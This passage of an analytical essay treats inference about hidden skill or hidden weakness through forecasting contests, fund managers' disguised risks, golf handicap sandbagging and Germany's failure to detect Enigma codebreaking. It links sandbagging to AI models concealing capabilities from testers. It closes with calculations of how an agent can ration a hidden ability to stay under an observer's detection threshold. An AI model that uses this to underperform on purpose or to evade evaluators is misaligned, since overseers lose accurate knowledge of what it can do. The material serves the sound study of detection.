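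Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare two forecasters by the probabilities each gave to what actually happened, much as Fishtest compares two hypotheses about a chess engine. Suppose that every day the expert gives rain an 80% chance and the novice gives it 50%. The ratio of the expert's probability to the novice's is multiplied by 1.6 each day it rains and by 0.4 each day it stays dry. If the expert is right about the 80%, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.193 a day, so the ratio will typically reach 20 after about 16 days. A rival using any method has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting 20 times ahead of someone who knows the true probabilities.

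Feinberg and Stewart instead check each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. The novice's constant 50% looks perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 days, but it rained on 80% of the 500 days when the expert said 80%, so the novice was miscalibrated on those days.

Neither method requires the tester to know how predictable the weather is, since both forecasters face the same weather. But an ignorant forecaster can win if the other is also ignorant, and a forecaster who can see the expert's predictions can tie by copying them.

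### Fund managers with hidden risks

Fund managers gain by looking better than they are, unlike golfers who want a generous handicap. Investors see a manager's yearly returns but usually have little idea how the manager achieved them.

Honest luck alone makes these records hard to read. A manager's *information ratio* is the average yearly return in excess of a benchmark, divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of that excess. An average of 2% with a volatility of 4% gives a ratio of 0.5. After *T* years, the standard error of the average is 4% ÷ √*T*, so the average is two standard errors above zero when

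2% = 2 × 4% ÷ √*T*, which gives √*T* = 4 and *T* = 16 years.

Even then, a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only about an even chance of clearing the bar, because the actual average is as likely to fall short of 2% as to exceed it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 31 years. Using monthly returns doesn't shorten the wait, since each month has a twelfth of the excess return and more noise relative to that return. An investor has to wait for the years to pass, whereas a chess developer can run another 100,000 games if the first batch isn't enough.

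Suppose 50 managers out of 1,000 have this skill and the other 950 have none. After 16 years, about 25 of the skilled managers will be at least two standard errors ahead, along with about 22 of the unskilled ones. An investor who picks one of these managers at random has only a slightly better than even chance of picking a skilled one.

That calculation assumes that the returns observed so far are typical, but a manager can arrange for atypical ones. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2008) show that an unskilled manager can mimic a skilled one by taking a fair bet that wins 10% with probability 10/11 and loses everything with probability 1/11, for example by selling contracts that pay out only in a crash. The bet adds nothing to the expected value of the fund, because 10/11 × 110 = 100. But in most years investors see an extra 10%, and on a fund of $100 million a manager who keeps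 20% of the gains collects $2 million. The chance of five such years in a row is (10/11)⁵, or 62%. In general, an unskilled manager can have a 50% chance of copying a record that doubles investors' money relative to safe investments.

Smaller bets are safer for the manager and nearly as convincing. A manager who wants to show a steady 2% a year need only accept a 1 in 51 chance of disaster each year, and has a 73% chance of getting through 16 years without one. The record would have no volatility and look much better than the honest manager's, who had an even chance of passing. Sixteen years without a disaster are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly risk as high as 17%.

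Foster and Young conclude that investors can hardly tell skilled managers from unskilled ones by their pay schemes unless they know what strategies the managers are using. If a scheme has no penalties for poor performance, unskilled managers can earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled. Their later paper, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, finds that unskilled managers who mimic skilled ones can still capture a sizable part of the fees when investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose penalties.

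*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* reports that the economist Raghuram Rajan calls returns of this kind *fake alpha*. The article's conclusion about contracts is somewhat more hopeful. In its model, a long-term contract can deter hidden gambles by adjusting when the manager is paid based on cumulative performance. The managers in this model have skill but may choose to gamble instead of using it, and deterring them is easier than screening out managers who have no skill.

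Investors could also ask to see a fund's positions. Even someone who couldn't pick shares could then easily recognise a fund that had sold a large amount of crash insurance, but the investors would no longer be judging by results alone.

### Professional forecasters and AI bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions. Its *FutureEval* includes a seasonal tournament with $50,000 in prizes, in which developers enter bots that forecast without human help. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answers a subset of the questions.

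*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the design for the spring season. The bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the questions the professionals hadn't been asked, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot make the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had to answer in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said, which prevented copying.

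The bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
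| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, and the interval in the last row follows from its p-value of 0.935. A gap of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A gap of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.13% instead of 50%. The summer result is a statistical tie, though the interval is also consistent with a real difference of several points in either direction.

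More questions would narrow it only slowly. The spring results imply a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so Metaculus would need about 2,600 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1 point. That would take 26 seasons like that one, and the bots would be quite different systems long before the last season ended.

The teams' averages also hide some differences. In spring, the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. In summer, four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. If Metaculus had judged AI forecasting by all the bots, it would have concluded that the professionals were still well ahead. The ten best bots give a better lower bound on what AI can do.

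The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate set of questions comparing AI models with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records.

A calibration score could not have shown any of this. About 33% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved as yes, so a bot that answered 33% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but it would have lost by about 63 points a question to a forecaster who knew all the answers. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise. He concludes that forecasters can only be compared with each other, and that the comparison should include some groups whose ability people already roughly know.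 The professionals are such a group, and because they answered the same questions, the tie is informative even though nobody knows how predictable those questions were.

An upper bound also depends on that unknown. If news events are mostly unpredictable and the professionals are close to the best possible forecast, a far more capable bot would also tie with them. If much better forecasts are possible, the tie is stronger evidence of the current bots' limits. The scores can't distinguish these cases unless some forecaster, human or machine, starts to do clearly better than the rest.

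## Golf handicaps, where players gain by looking weak

A golfer entering a handicap competition may want a bad record, unlike a forecaster or fund manager. A *handicap* is a number of strokes that golfers subtract from their scores so that weaker players can compete with stronger ones. The lower score wins, so a player who takes 90 shots with a handicap of 20 has a *net* score of 70 and beats one who takes 76 with a handicap of 5, for a net score of 71. Since handicaps are based on past scores, a strong player with a poor record has an advantage. Golfers call it sandbagging when a player builds such a record on purpose, and AI researchers now use the same word for models that hide what they can do. The club committee that polices handicaps has little evidence besides scorecards.

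### How the World Handicap System works

The World Handicap System, which the United States Golf Association (USGA) and its British-based counterpart, the R&A, introduced in 2020, turns each round into a *score differential*:

score differential = (adjusted score − course rating) × 113 ÷ slope rating

The course rating is the score expected of an expert. The slope rating measures how much harder the course is for an ordinary golfer than for an expert, and 113 is the standard value. The adjustment limits the damage from any one hole to two over par plus the player's handicap strokes there, so one disaster, real or staged, can't ruin a card. (There is also a small correction for the day's conditions.)

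A player's *Handicap Index* is the average of the best 8 of their last 20 differentials. It reflects their good rounds more than their typical ones, and an honest golfer matches or beats it in only about one round in five.

If a golfer beats their index by 7 to 9.9 strokes, the system takes one stroke off each of the last 20 differentials, which lowers the index by one. If the golfer beats it by 10 or more, the system takes off two. USGA's *Rules of Handicapping FAQs* describes the limits on how far an index can rise. The system compares each new index with the player's lowest of the past year, halves the part of any rise beyond 3 strokes, and allows no rise beyond 5.

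The committee can also change or withdraw an index after hearing from the player. The USGA's *Local Guidance for Rule 7* suggests considering injuries, competition results and reports from other members. If a player fails to post a score, the committee can enter a copy of that player's best or worst recent score, depending on what it thinks the player intended.

### How many rounds a sandbagger must spoil

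Suppose Pat's last 20 differentials, from best to worst, are 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21. The best eight add up to 80, so the index is 10.0. The other 12 rounds could have been much worse without changing it. To raise the index, Pat has to spoil good rounds, for example by playing the last few holes badly whenever a round is going well. The table assumes that each spoiled round becomes a 22 and that Pat's lowest index of the past year is 10.0.

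| Best rounds spoiled | Average of best 8 | Index after the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 15.0 | 14.0 |
| 11 | 17.0 | 15.0 |

Pat could gain about three strokes by spoiling four or five rounds, but gaining the full five would take eleven spoiled rounds. Adding three strokes to every round on a course with the standard slope would also gain three, and no single score would look odd. After a full year at 15.0, Pat's lowest index of the past year would also be 15.0, and Pat could start raising the index again.

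With an index of 15.0, Pat can now enter a competition and play normally. The USGA's *Score Frequency/Probability Table* gives the odds of beating an index by various margins. Pat will produce a differential of 10.0 or better about once in 5 rounds, while an honest golfer with the same index would do so once in 69. Pat would do this twice in a row about 1 time in 27, and the honest golfer about 1 time in 4,700.

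The automatic penalty is less of a threat. It requires a differential of 8.0 or better, which Pat achieves in about one round in 14, and the usual cut of one stroke would leave Pat with four of the five unfairly gained strokes. Pat can also avoid the penalty by wasting a shot or two near the end of the round.

### Knuth's odds

Dean Knuth, a former senior director of the USGA's handicap department, developed tables like this to catch sandbaggers. Officials used one at the 2010 World Amateur Handicap Championship in Myrtle Beach, where nearly 3,100 golfers played on 59 courses. *Sandbagger's Hell at the World Am* (Gorant, 2010) describes a player with an index of 19.4 who beat it by 10 strokes on the first day. According to the table, the odds against this were 37,000 to 1.

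The current table gives much shorter odds than the older one, which survives as USGA's *Exceptional Tournament Score Probability Table*.

| Strokes better than the index | Older table, index 13.0–21.9 | Current table, index 15.0–19.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 21 |
| 5 | 1 in 174 | 1 in 69 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,138 | 1 in 451 |
| 10 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 1,432 |

If all 3,100 players had been honest golfers in this range, we would expect about two such rounds a day under the current table and about one every twelve days under the older one. The formula for the index changed between the tables, from 96% of the average of the best 10 to the average of the best 8, but that can't explain the gap, because Pat's honest record gives 10.3 under the old formula and 10.0 under the new one. The newer table may include sandbaggers' own scores, which would make great rounds look more common. The frequency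 of such rare events is also hard to estimate, and a committee that disqualifies people on these odds depends on that estimate.

### Honest players who look guilty

The tournament disqualified 30 golfers. Golf Digest's *BUSTED!* (2010) describes some of them under false names. J.D., with a handicap index of 24.4, had three rounds with odds of 40 to 1, 130 to 1 and 1,650 to 1. Slim, with an index of 8.8, had one round at 121 to 1 and two at 21 to 1.

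Multiplying gives about 1 in 8.6 million for J.D. and 1 in 53,000 for Slim, but these products exaggerate the case against them. Three scores can be jointly improbable in many ways, such as one freak round and two ordinary ones, or three that are all rather good. If the product is *p*, and the rounds are independent, the chance that an honest golfer's three rounds give a product that small is

*p* × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = ln(1/*p*).

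For J.D. this is about 1 in 59,000, so an honest golfer would look that guilty in about one tournament in 19. For Slim it is about 1 in 750, and a field of 3,100 honest golfers would contain about four like him. (Slim's handicap dropped from 11 to 10 after the first round. If this was a penalty rather than a change of course, his later scores were more impressive than the odds suggest, and the four might be closer to one.)

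The rounds may not be independent either. Golf Digest's list of sandbaggers' favourite excuses includes new clubs and a great lesson from a professional, and either, if true, could improve all three scores. The odds show that a handicap is probably wrong, but not that the player cheated. That is enough reason to cut the handicap, since an improved golfer shouldn't get the extra strokes either, but disqualification for cheating needs more evidence. The officials looked for it by checking tournament histories and phoning the players' home clubs, where some professionals said they had been expecting the call.

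The American national rule of 1991 for reducing handicaps has the same problem on a larger scale. It cut a golfer's index after at least two exceptional tournament scores. Knuth, Scheid and Engel, who describe the rule in *Outlier identification procedure for reduction of handicaps*, aimed for about a 1 in 200 chance of penalising an honest player, and thought that 1 in 50 would penalise too many. The rule reduced the handicaps of about 16,000 of 3.4 million golfers, or 0.47%. If all 3.4 million had been honest, a rule with an error rate of 1 in 200 would have reduced the handicaps of 17,000.

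The rule may still have caught some sandbaggers. Golfers who played fewer than two tournaments couldn't trigger it, and the final error rate was nearer 1 in 300 for average players and 1 in 400 for good ones. But honest golfers could have made up a large share of the 16,000. Of 7,200 clubs surveyed, 92% said that the change was good and identified the right golfers. Knuth and colleagues report no test on golfers known to be cheating, so we don't know what share of sandbaggers the rule caught or how many of its targets were innocent.

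Recent figures don't settle the matter. National Club Golfer's *World Handicap System data reveals how often golfers play* gives results for over 6.5 million golfers in 2025, of whom 3.1% had at least one exceptional score. Men posted an average of 23 scores. By the USGA's current table, an honest golfer with an index between 15 and 20 would have about a 9% chance of an exceptional score in that many rounds, so luck alone could produce more penalties than golfers received.

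In the same data, men with handicaps between 10.1 and 20 averaged 18.3 in competitions and 18.5 in other rounds. The small difference suggests that golfers in general don't sandbag, but the average could hide a few who do. Knuth estimates on his website, Pope of Slope, that only 1–2% of golfers are sandbaggers. If 2% played five strokes better in competitions, the average would change by only 0.1.

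Comparing each golfer's own casual and competition scores is more promising. The USGA offers American clubs a review tool that does this. The average man posts about 6 competition rounds and 17 other rounds a year. If his differentials have a standard deviation of 4, the gap between the two averages has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 strokes. The comparison could therefore expose a sandbagger whose casual scores are five strokes too high, but would often miss one whose scores are two strokes too high.

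Asking golfers whether they inflate their handicaps doesn't help much, because people willing to fake a scorecard may also be willing to lie in a survey. In *Sandbagging*, Sachau, Simmering and colleagues (2014) surveyed over 2,400 golfers, and the vast majority said they wouldn't inflate their handicaps even if they could get away with it.

### Why nobody can prove weakness

Sonny, a player at the 2010 championship, had the opposite problem. He entered with an index of 4.0 and shot 106, 96, 93 and 88, about what one would expect from a 24-handicapper. Officials let him finish because his low handicap hurt only him. Knuth thinks about 10% of golfers have such *vanity handicaps*, which makes them far more common than sandbaggers. They are also much easier to expose, because a strong player can shoot a 95 on purpose by hitting a few balls into a lake, but a weak player can't produce strong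 scores on demand.

A stronger agent can generally produce any result that a weaker one can, but not the reverse, so bad results alone don't put an upper bound on an agent's ability. The handicap formula partly reflects this by counting only the best 8 of 20 rounds. The argument assumes that the stronger agent has all of the weaker one's abilities, which a higher rating doesn't guarantee. The Go program KataGo was rated far above the attacker that beat it, but there is no evidence that it could have carried out the same attack.

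The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, explained in 1981 why agents who want to look strong often end up revealing exactly how strong they are. Suppose five sellers have goods worth $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500. Each can stay silent or prove what their goods are worth, but can't fake the proof. If all stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $300.

- The sellers with goods worth $400 and $500 do better by proving it. The average among the silent sellers then falls to $200.
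- The seller with goods worth $300 now gains by proving it, and the average falls to $150.
- The seller with goods worth $200 does the same. Only the $100 seller is left, and buyers can infer the value from the silence.

The argument holds only if proof is cheap and buyers know that every seller could provide it. A sceptical buyer then learns the quality of every seller's goods without inspecting them. A golfer trying to get into a strong team is in much the same position as these sellers, because a selector who sees no good scores will assume there are none.

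The reasoning fails for golfers who want a high handicap. To start the same chain from the other end, the weakest golfer would have to prove how weak he is. He can show a card of 110, but so can everybody else, and a committee has no reason to treat players without such a card as strong. A committee that assumed every golfer was an expert until proved otherwise would be unfair to real beginners, who couldn't prove they were beginners. More bad scorecards wouldn't help them, for the same reason that repeated failures couldn't rule out holding back in the earlier Bayesian example. Another kind of evidence, such as a doctor's letter about a bad shoulder, might help.

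### The ratchet effect

Workers and factory managers also have reason to look weak when good results bring harder targets. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Soviet planning is the standard example. Planners paid bonuses for meeting a target and then based the next target on what the factory had produced.

Say a factory can make 120 tractors a year, its first target is 100, and each new target is 5% above the last year's output. If it makes 120, it earns one bonus and then faces a target of 126, which it can't meet. If it makes only enough to meet each target, its targets are 100, 105, about 110 and about 116, and it earns four bonuses before the target passes 120. In the first year, the planners see a factory that seems able to make 100.

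The sociologist Donald Roy saw the effect while working as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. He reported in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952) that the company paid by the piece and guaranteed him 85 cents an hour. Operators kept their recorded earnings to about $1.25 an hour. One of them told Roy that if he turned in work worth $1.50 an hour, the company would retime the job and halve the price. The same work would then earn 75 cents an hour, less than the guarantee. For a worker who could earn $1.50, a record of $1.25 understated his capability by a sixth.

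A handicap works like one of these targets, since a golfer who plays well has to play better next time to win. But a machine operator can hold back for his whole career and still be paid every week, while a sandbagger has to stop holding back to win anything.

### Why golf is easier than most cases

In a large competition, a sandbagger has to play very well to win. Knuth and colleagues note that in a field of 100, somebody will probably have a 1-in-100 day and ought to win. With an index of 15.0, Pat can match such a score about once in seven rounds, so Pat can expect to win roughly one such event in seven instead of one in a hundred. Over ten events, Pat's chance of winning at least twice is over 40%, compared with about 0.4% for an honest player.

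Committees can therefore look for repeat winners without examining how anyone played. Knuth's Pope of Slope describes a points system for golfers who repeatedly finish in the top five of competitions with at least 50 players. The system can catch someone who wins often by margins too small to trigger the automatic penalty. An AI model that hides an ability during a test, however, may never need to use it where the testers can see.

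Committees can also compare a golfer with millions of others who play the same game under similar conditions, and whose scores show how much an honest 15-handicapper varies from day to day. Even with this data, the two tables differ by a factor of 26 for a round ten strokes better than the index. An evaluator facing the first agent of its kind has no such population to compare it with.

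## Why Germany did not infer from its losses that Enigma was being read

The German navy in the Second World War had to work out from its losses whether the enemy had a hidden ability at all, whereas a golf committee already knows that sandbagging exists and roughly how common it is. German naval headquarters directed the U-boats (submarines) by radio, encrypting its messages with a machine called Enigma. From 1941, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, and later American ones, read many of these messages. The Germans saw only the effects: convoys turned away from waiting U-boats, supply ships sank in remote waters, and aircraft arrived at secret meetings.

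### The inquiries of 1940 and 1941

After the British sank a U-boat in 1940, Erhard Maertens, an admiral who later became chief of naval intelligence, argued that they could have used its cipher material only if four things had happened: the crew had failed to destroy the machine or change its settings, the water-soluble ink on the secret papers had survived, the British had worked out how the settings in use differed from the printed list, and they had extracted the right intelligence in time to save a convoy. He thought each was unlikely and the combination impossible.

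If each of the four failures had one chance in ten and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But a crew that abandons ship in a panic may leave both the machine and dry papers behind, so the failures tend to occur together. The argument also covered only capture, not the recovery of settings by mathematics and machinery.

In August 1941, the British captured U-570. Maertens reported in October that the enemy couldn't be reading current messages. On the next page he conceded that if the British had found the machine and all the key documents intact, they could have read current messages until November, when the settings on board ran out.

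In September 1941, U-111 radioed the details of a meeting in Tarrafal Bay in the Cape Verde Islands. Four days later a British submarine arrived there, met three U-boats and sank none of them. Maertens couldn't believe that the British would have handled the attack so badly if they had read the message, but they had read it. He treated their poor performance as an upper bound on what they knew, although an attack can fail even with good intelligence. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) examines that October's evaluation, which found no problem with the cipher.

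Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wanted better security anyway, according to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology. On 1 February 1942 his Atlantic boats switched to an Enigma with four rotors instead of three. *Triton Strikes Back* describes how Bletchley Park completely lost the ability to read the U-boat traffic and didn't regain it until December.

The change gave the Germans an accidental test: if the British had been reading the old machine, German results should have improved once they couldn't. Results did improve, but the United States had just entered the war, and its coastal shipping was sailing largely without escorts. Other results moved in the opposite direction from what codebreaking alone would have produced. The history site Weapons and Warfare reports that two-thirds of convoys escaped detection in August and September 1942, when the Allies couldn't read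 the U-boat messages, but fewer than half did in the first five months of 1943, when they often could. More U-boats were at sea by then, and this and many other changes outweighed the effect of the codebreaking.

### The inquiry of 1943

For two and a half weeks in January 1943, the U-boats found no convoys on the North Atlantic routes to Britain. Apart from chance sightings, they found few in February, and single boats at the ends of patrol lines spotted most of those, as if the convoys were steering around the lines. Destroyers also came upon a U-boat refuelling an Italian submarine in mid-ocean, far from any destroyer base. Dönitz asked Maertens to investigate again.

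This time the Germans had more evidence than their losses, because their codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading Allied convoy messages. Some of these included estimates of U-boat positions. In April, one estimate put 20 boats in an area where a group of 18 was operating. Dönitz's war diary for 16 March, in U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1943), records that a convoy had changed course to avoid an area where the Allies believed there were 12 U-boats. Dönitz guessed that the Allies had issued a position estimate that the B-Dienst had missed, but this doesn't explain how the Allies knew where the boats were.

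Maertens could explain most of this without codebreaking. The Allied estimates gave direction-finding as their source, meaning that listening stations had taken bearings on the U-boats' transmissions. The estimates for two groups of boats were vague, and he thought codebreaking would have made them exact. Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting U-boats' departures and headings. In February the Germans had also recovered a new radar from a bomber shot down at Rotterdam. It worked on a wavelength of 9.7 centimetres, which the U-boats' warning receivers couldn't detect.

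| Explanation | Evidence the Germans had | What it explained badly |
|---|---|---|
| Direction-finding | Allied estimates named it as their source | Boats located after days of radio silence |
| Airborne radar | The set found at Rotterdam | Encounters far from known air patrols |
| Agents in port | The Resistance papers | Positions in mid-ocean weeks later |
| Captured keys | Boats lost in unknown circumstances | Allied success after the keys expired |
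| Codebreaking | Estimates that were often accurate | Estimates that were sometimes vague |

Each alternative explanation had a weakness, but together they could account for nearly everything the Germans observed. Dönitz concluded that, with two or three doubtful exceptions, the enemy was finding his boats mainly by airborne radar, though he had no evidence yet that the new radar set was in use over the open Atlantic. On 27 April he found it disquieting that the Allies suspected U-boats in an area where nobody had used a radio for several days. This was strong evidence against direction-finding, but radar was still a possible explanation.

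Radar was a good explanation as well as a convenient one, since airborne radar was the U-boats' chief enemy in direct combat for most of the war, according to the U.S. Navy's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence*. Even before radar became a serious threat, ordinary sightings could explain a lot. U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1941) records that in September 1941 Dönitz moved part of a patrol because aircraft had seen it and he reasoned that the enemy could now avoid it.

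### Warnings in 1943 and 1944

In August 1943, a German agent reported from Washington that the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal US National Security Agency history, says that German military intelligence considered the agent its best in the city. The naval staff thought the report very improbable but ordered another check. Its analysts also noticed that, for part of that month, Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat rendezvous. They left codebreaking open as a possibility but preferred to blame radar and treason.

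The worst alarm came in March 1944. Allied forces had sunk the tanker *Charlotte Schliemann* in the Indian Ocean in February, and a month later they sank its replacement, the *Brake*. A U-boat commander who had been refuelling from the *Brake* radioed that the Allies had presumably been getting systematic information about the supply meetings. Headquarters cancelled a planned meeting and sent the boats new Enigma settings based on the names of crew members. It identified the men by their service numbers, so that only those boats' commanders could work out the settings.

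The U.S. Navy's *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a history by the codebreakers, points out that such measures protect against captured papers and talkative prisoners. They do little against cryptanalysis, which works out the settings from the messages. The Germans then investigated the two sinkings at length and apparently concluded that the Allies could have located the ships by direction-finding and analysis of the radio traffic alone.

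### How the Allies hid their source

Allied commanders tried to give the Germans another explanation for each attack. Before attacking U-boats, or ships carrying supplies to the German army in North Africa, they usually sent an aircraft to sight the target, so that the victims could blame the aircraft. Meyer notes that the Allies didn't always do this before attacking U-boat meetings, and that they didn't do it before attacking the *Brake*.

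The Allies could read German messages to learn whether Germany suspected that Enigma was being read, an advantage that few agents with something to hide can count on. After each attack based on decrypts, American codebreakers searched German messages for signs of alarm. In August 1943 Dönitz told a commander to use the special officers' settings for his next meeting, and the Americans took eight days to read the reply.

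The Allies were also lucky. In March 1944 the Germans decrypted a very accurate Allied estimate of U-843's position, and the U-boat's commander couldn't recall any Allied ship or aircraft seeing him. The Americans had taken the position from his own message of 24 March and worried that they had given themselves away. But anyone who took a good bearing on that transmission could have made the same estimate.

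The Allies sometimes left known targets alone. In June 1941, when British warships were using decrypts to hunt German supply ships in the Atlantic, the Admiralty decided to spare the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim* so that the losses would look less complete. Other British warships met them by chance, and the Germans lost both. An observer who assumed that the British had attacked every ship they knew about would have been wrong about these two, and could not have discovered the mistake from the losses.

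The best-known story of this kind is F. W. Winterbotham's false claim in *The Ultra Secret* (1974) that Churchill knew German bombers would attack Coventry in November 1940 and let it happen to protect the source. Winterbotham had helped distribute the decrypts, which described a large raid but didn't identify Coventry as the target. Churchill expected an attack on London.

The harm done by restraint in using decrypts is hard to measure, because it consists of things that didn't happen. General Bernard Freyberg, who lost Crete in May 1941, had received intelligence about the German plan from decrypts. His son later argued that the rules protecting the source had stopped Freyberg from moving troops to Maleme airfield, where the Germans broke through. The historian Antony Beevor thinks that Freyberg misread the intelligence and was preparing for a landing from the sea, in which case secrecy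 had little to do with the defeat.

### Improbable losses with two good explanations

The American codebreakers tried to see the evidence as the Germans would. They reviewed 48 major U-boat meetings between September 1943 and March 1944 and found that the U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21. The codebreakers thought this was too irregular for the Germans to draw a strong conclusion from, especially since the Germans were ready to believe that Allied patrols were everywhere.

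Some invented numbers show why they could be right even though 21 disturbed meetings is a lot. If patrols would disturb 10% of meetings by chance, the probability of 21 or more disturbed meetings out of 48 is about 1 in 670 million, and a German analyst could safely rule out chance. But suppose that radar and direction-finding would disturb 40% of meetings and codebreaking 45%, and that the analyst initially gives codebreaking a probability of 5%.

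| Explanation | Probability before | Share of meetings it would disturb | Probability after 21 of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 10% | about 0 |
| Radar and direction-finding | 45% | 40% | 89% |
| Codebreaking | 5% | 45% | 11% |

Nearly all the probability that chance loses goes to radar and direction-finding, because they were more probable than codebreaking at the start and predicted the results almost as well. The 21 disturbed meetings are only 1.13 times as probable under codebreaking as under radar and direction-finding. If the Allies were reading the messages and disturbing 45% of meetings, it would take about 1,000 meetings, or about twelve years at the rate of those seven months, for codebreaking to become 20 times as probable as radar and direction-finding.

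A few well-chosen cases can be stronger evidence than this. Suppose that in the southern Indian Ocean, where patrols were rare, radar and direction-finding had only a 2% chance of finding a given tanker, and codebreaking had a 40% chance. Two losses there would be 400 times as probable with codebreaking as without it, and would raise the probability of codebreaking from 11% to 98%. This is presumably why the loss of two tankers caused more alarm than years of losses in the Atlantic. But if the investigators decided that direction-finding had a 20% chance of finding each tanker, the factor would be only 4, and the probability of codebreaking would be about 33%. Their conclusion depended on how good they thought Allied direction-finding was, and they had no reliable way to measure it.

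An experiment could have avoided this problem. Headquarters could have used Enigma to arrange several meetings in empty parts of the ocean, sent no boats, and had someone watch from a distance. With no submarines there, neither radar nor direction finding could have led Allied forces to the meeting places, so if they kept arriving, they must have known what the messages said. Maertens doesn't seem to have tried this. It might not have worked against a careful enemy who ignored some of the messages, but that enemy would also have missed real targets.

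### How much a hidden ability can achieve

An agent that wants to keep an ability secret has to decide how often to use it. Suppose it succeeds in 10% of trials without the ability, and the observer knows this. The observer suspects a hidden ability when the number of successes is more than two standard errors above the expected number. In 400 trials, the expected number is 40 and the standard error is √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6, so the observer becomes suspicious above 52 successes. An agent that keeps count can use the ability for about 12 extra successes and then stop.

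| Trials | Expected successes | Extra successes that escape the alarm | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 6% |
| 400 | 40 | 12 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 120 | 0.3% |

A hundred times as many trials allow ten times as many hidden successes, but the hidden share of the trials falls to a tenth. A longer record therefore gives the observer a tighter bound on how often the agent is using the ability and a looser one on how much it has gained in total. (An agent that can't keep count has to be more careful. If it adds exactly 12 successes to a record that varies by chance, it sets off the alarm about half the time. To keep that risk to 5%, it can add only about 2 in 400 trials, or 21 in 40,000.)

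The agent in this example loses most of the benefit of its ability by hiding it. If full use of the ability would raise its success rate to 45%, it could have 180 successes in 400 trials. By stopping at 52, it gives up 128 of the 140 extra successes available. In 40,000 trials, it gives up more than 99% of the extra successes.

A good rival explanation makes hiding much easier. If the observer believes that radar alone would give the agent a 40% success rate, the observer won't become suspicious until there are about 180 successes in 400 trials. The agent could then use its ability fully and still have about an even chance of escaping notice. Longer records wouldn't reliably help an observer who isn't sure of the base rate. If the rate might be anything from 10% to 13%, the agent can hide at least 1,200 extra successes in 40,000 trials, instead of the 120 it could hide if the observer knew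 the rate.

Counting successes also gives each one equal weight, while the agent can save its ability for the trials that matter most. In the summer of 1943, the Allies concentrated on the U-boats that refuelled the others. By August they had destroyed nearly all the refuelling boats, and half the boats that reached distant waters in the Caribbean and off Brazil that summer did not return.

### Weak evidence or a failure to look

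Historians disagree about how much blame the Germans deserve. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* argues that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and dismissed rather obvious signs that Enigma was being read. They credited the Allies with better radar but not with better codebreaking. Her *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure* (2003) traces part of the German confidence in Enigma to statistics that neglected the practical mathematics of cipher machines. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of her book *Delusions of Intelligence*, adds that Germany's cipher makers did not accept that Enigma had been broken until Britain announced it in 1974.

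Meyer thinks the Germans were more suspicious than they later admitted. From 1943 they acted as if they knew the Allies were attacking Enigma on a large scale. They divided their messages among more and more keys and kept important orders off the radio. But they believed the Allies were getting the keys from traitors or captured boats. Since such a leak would have had the same effects as codebreaking, they couldn't tell from their losses that they were wrong.

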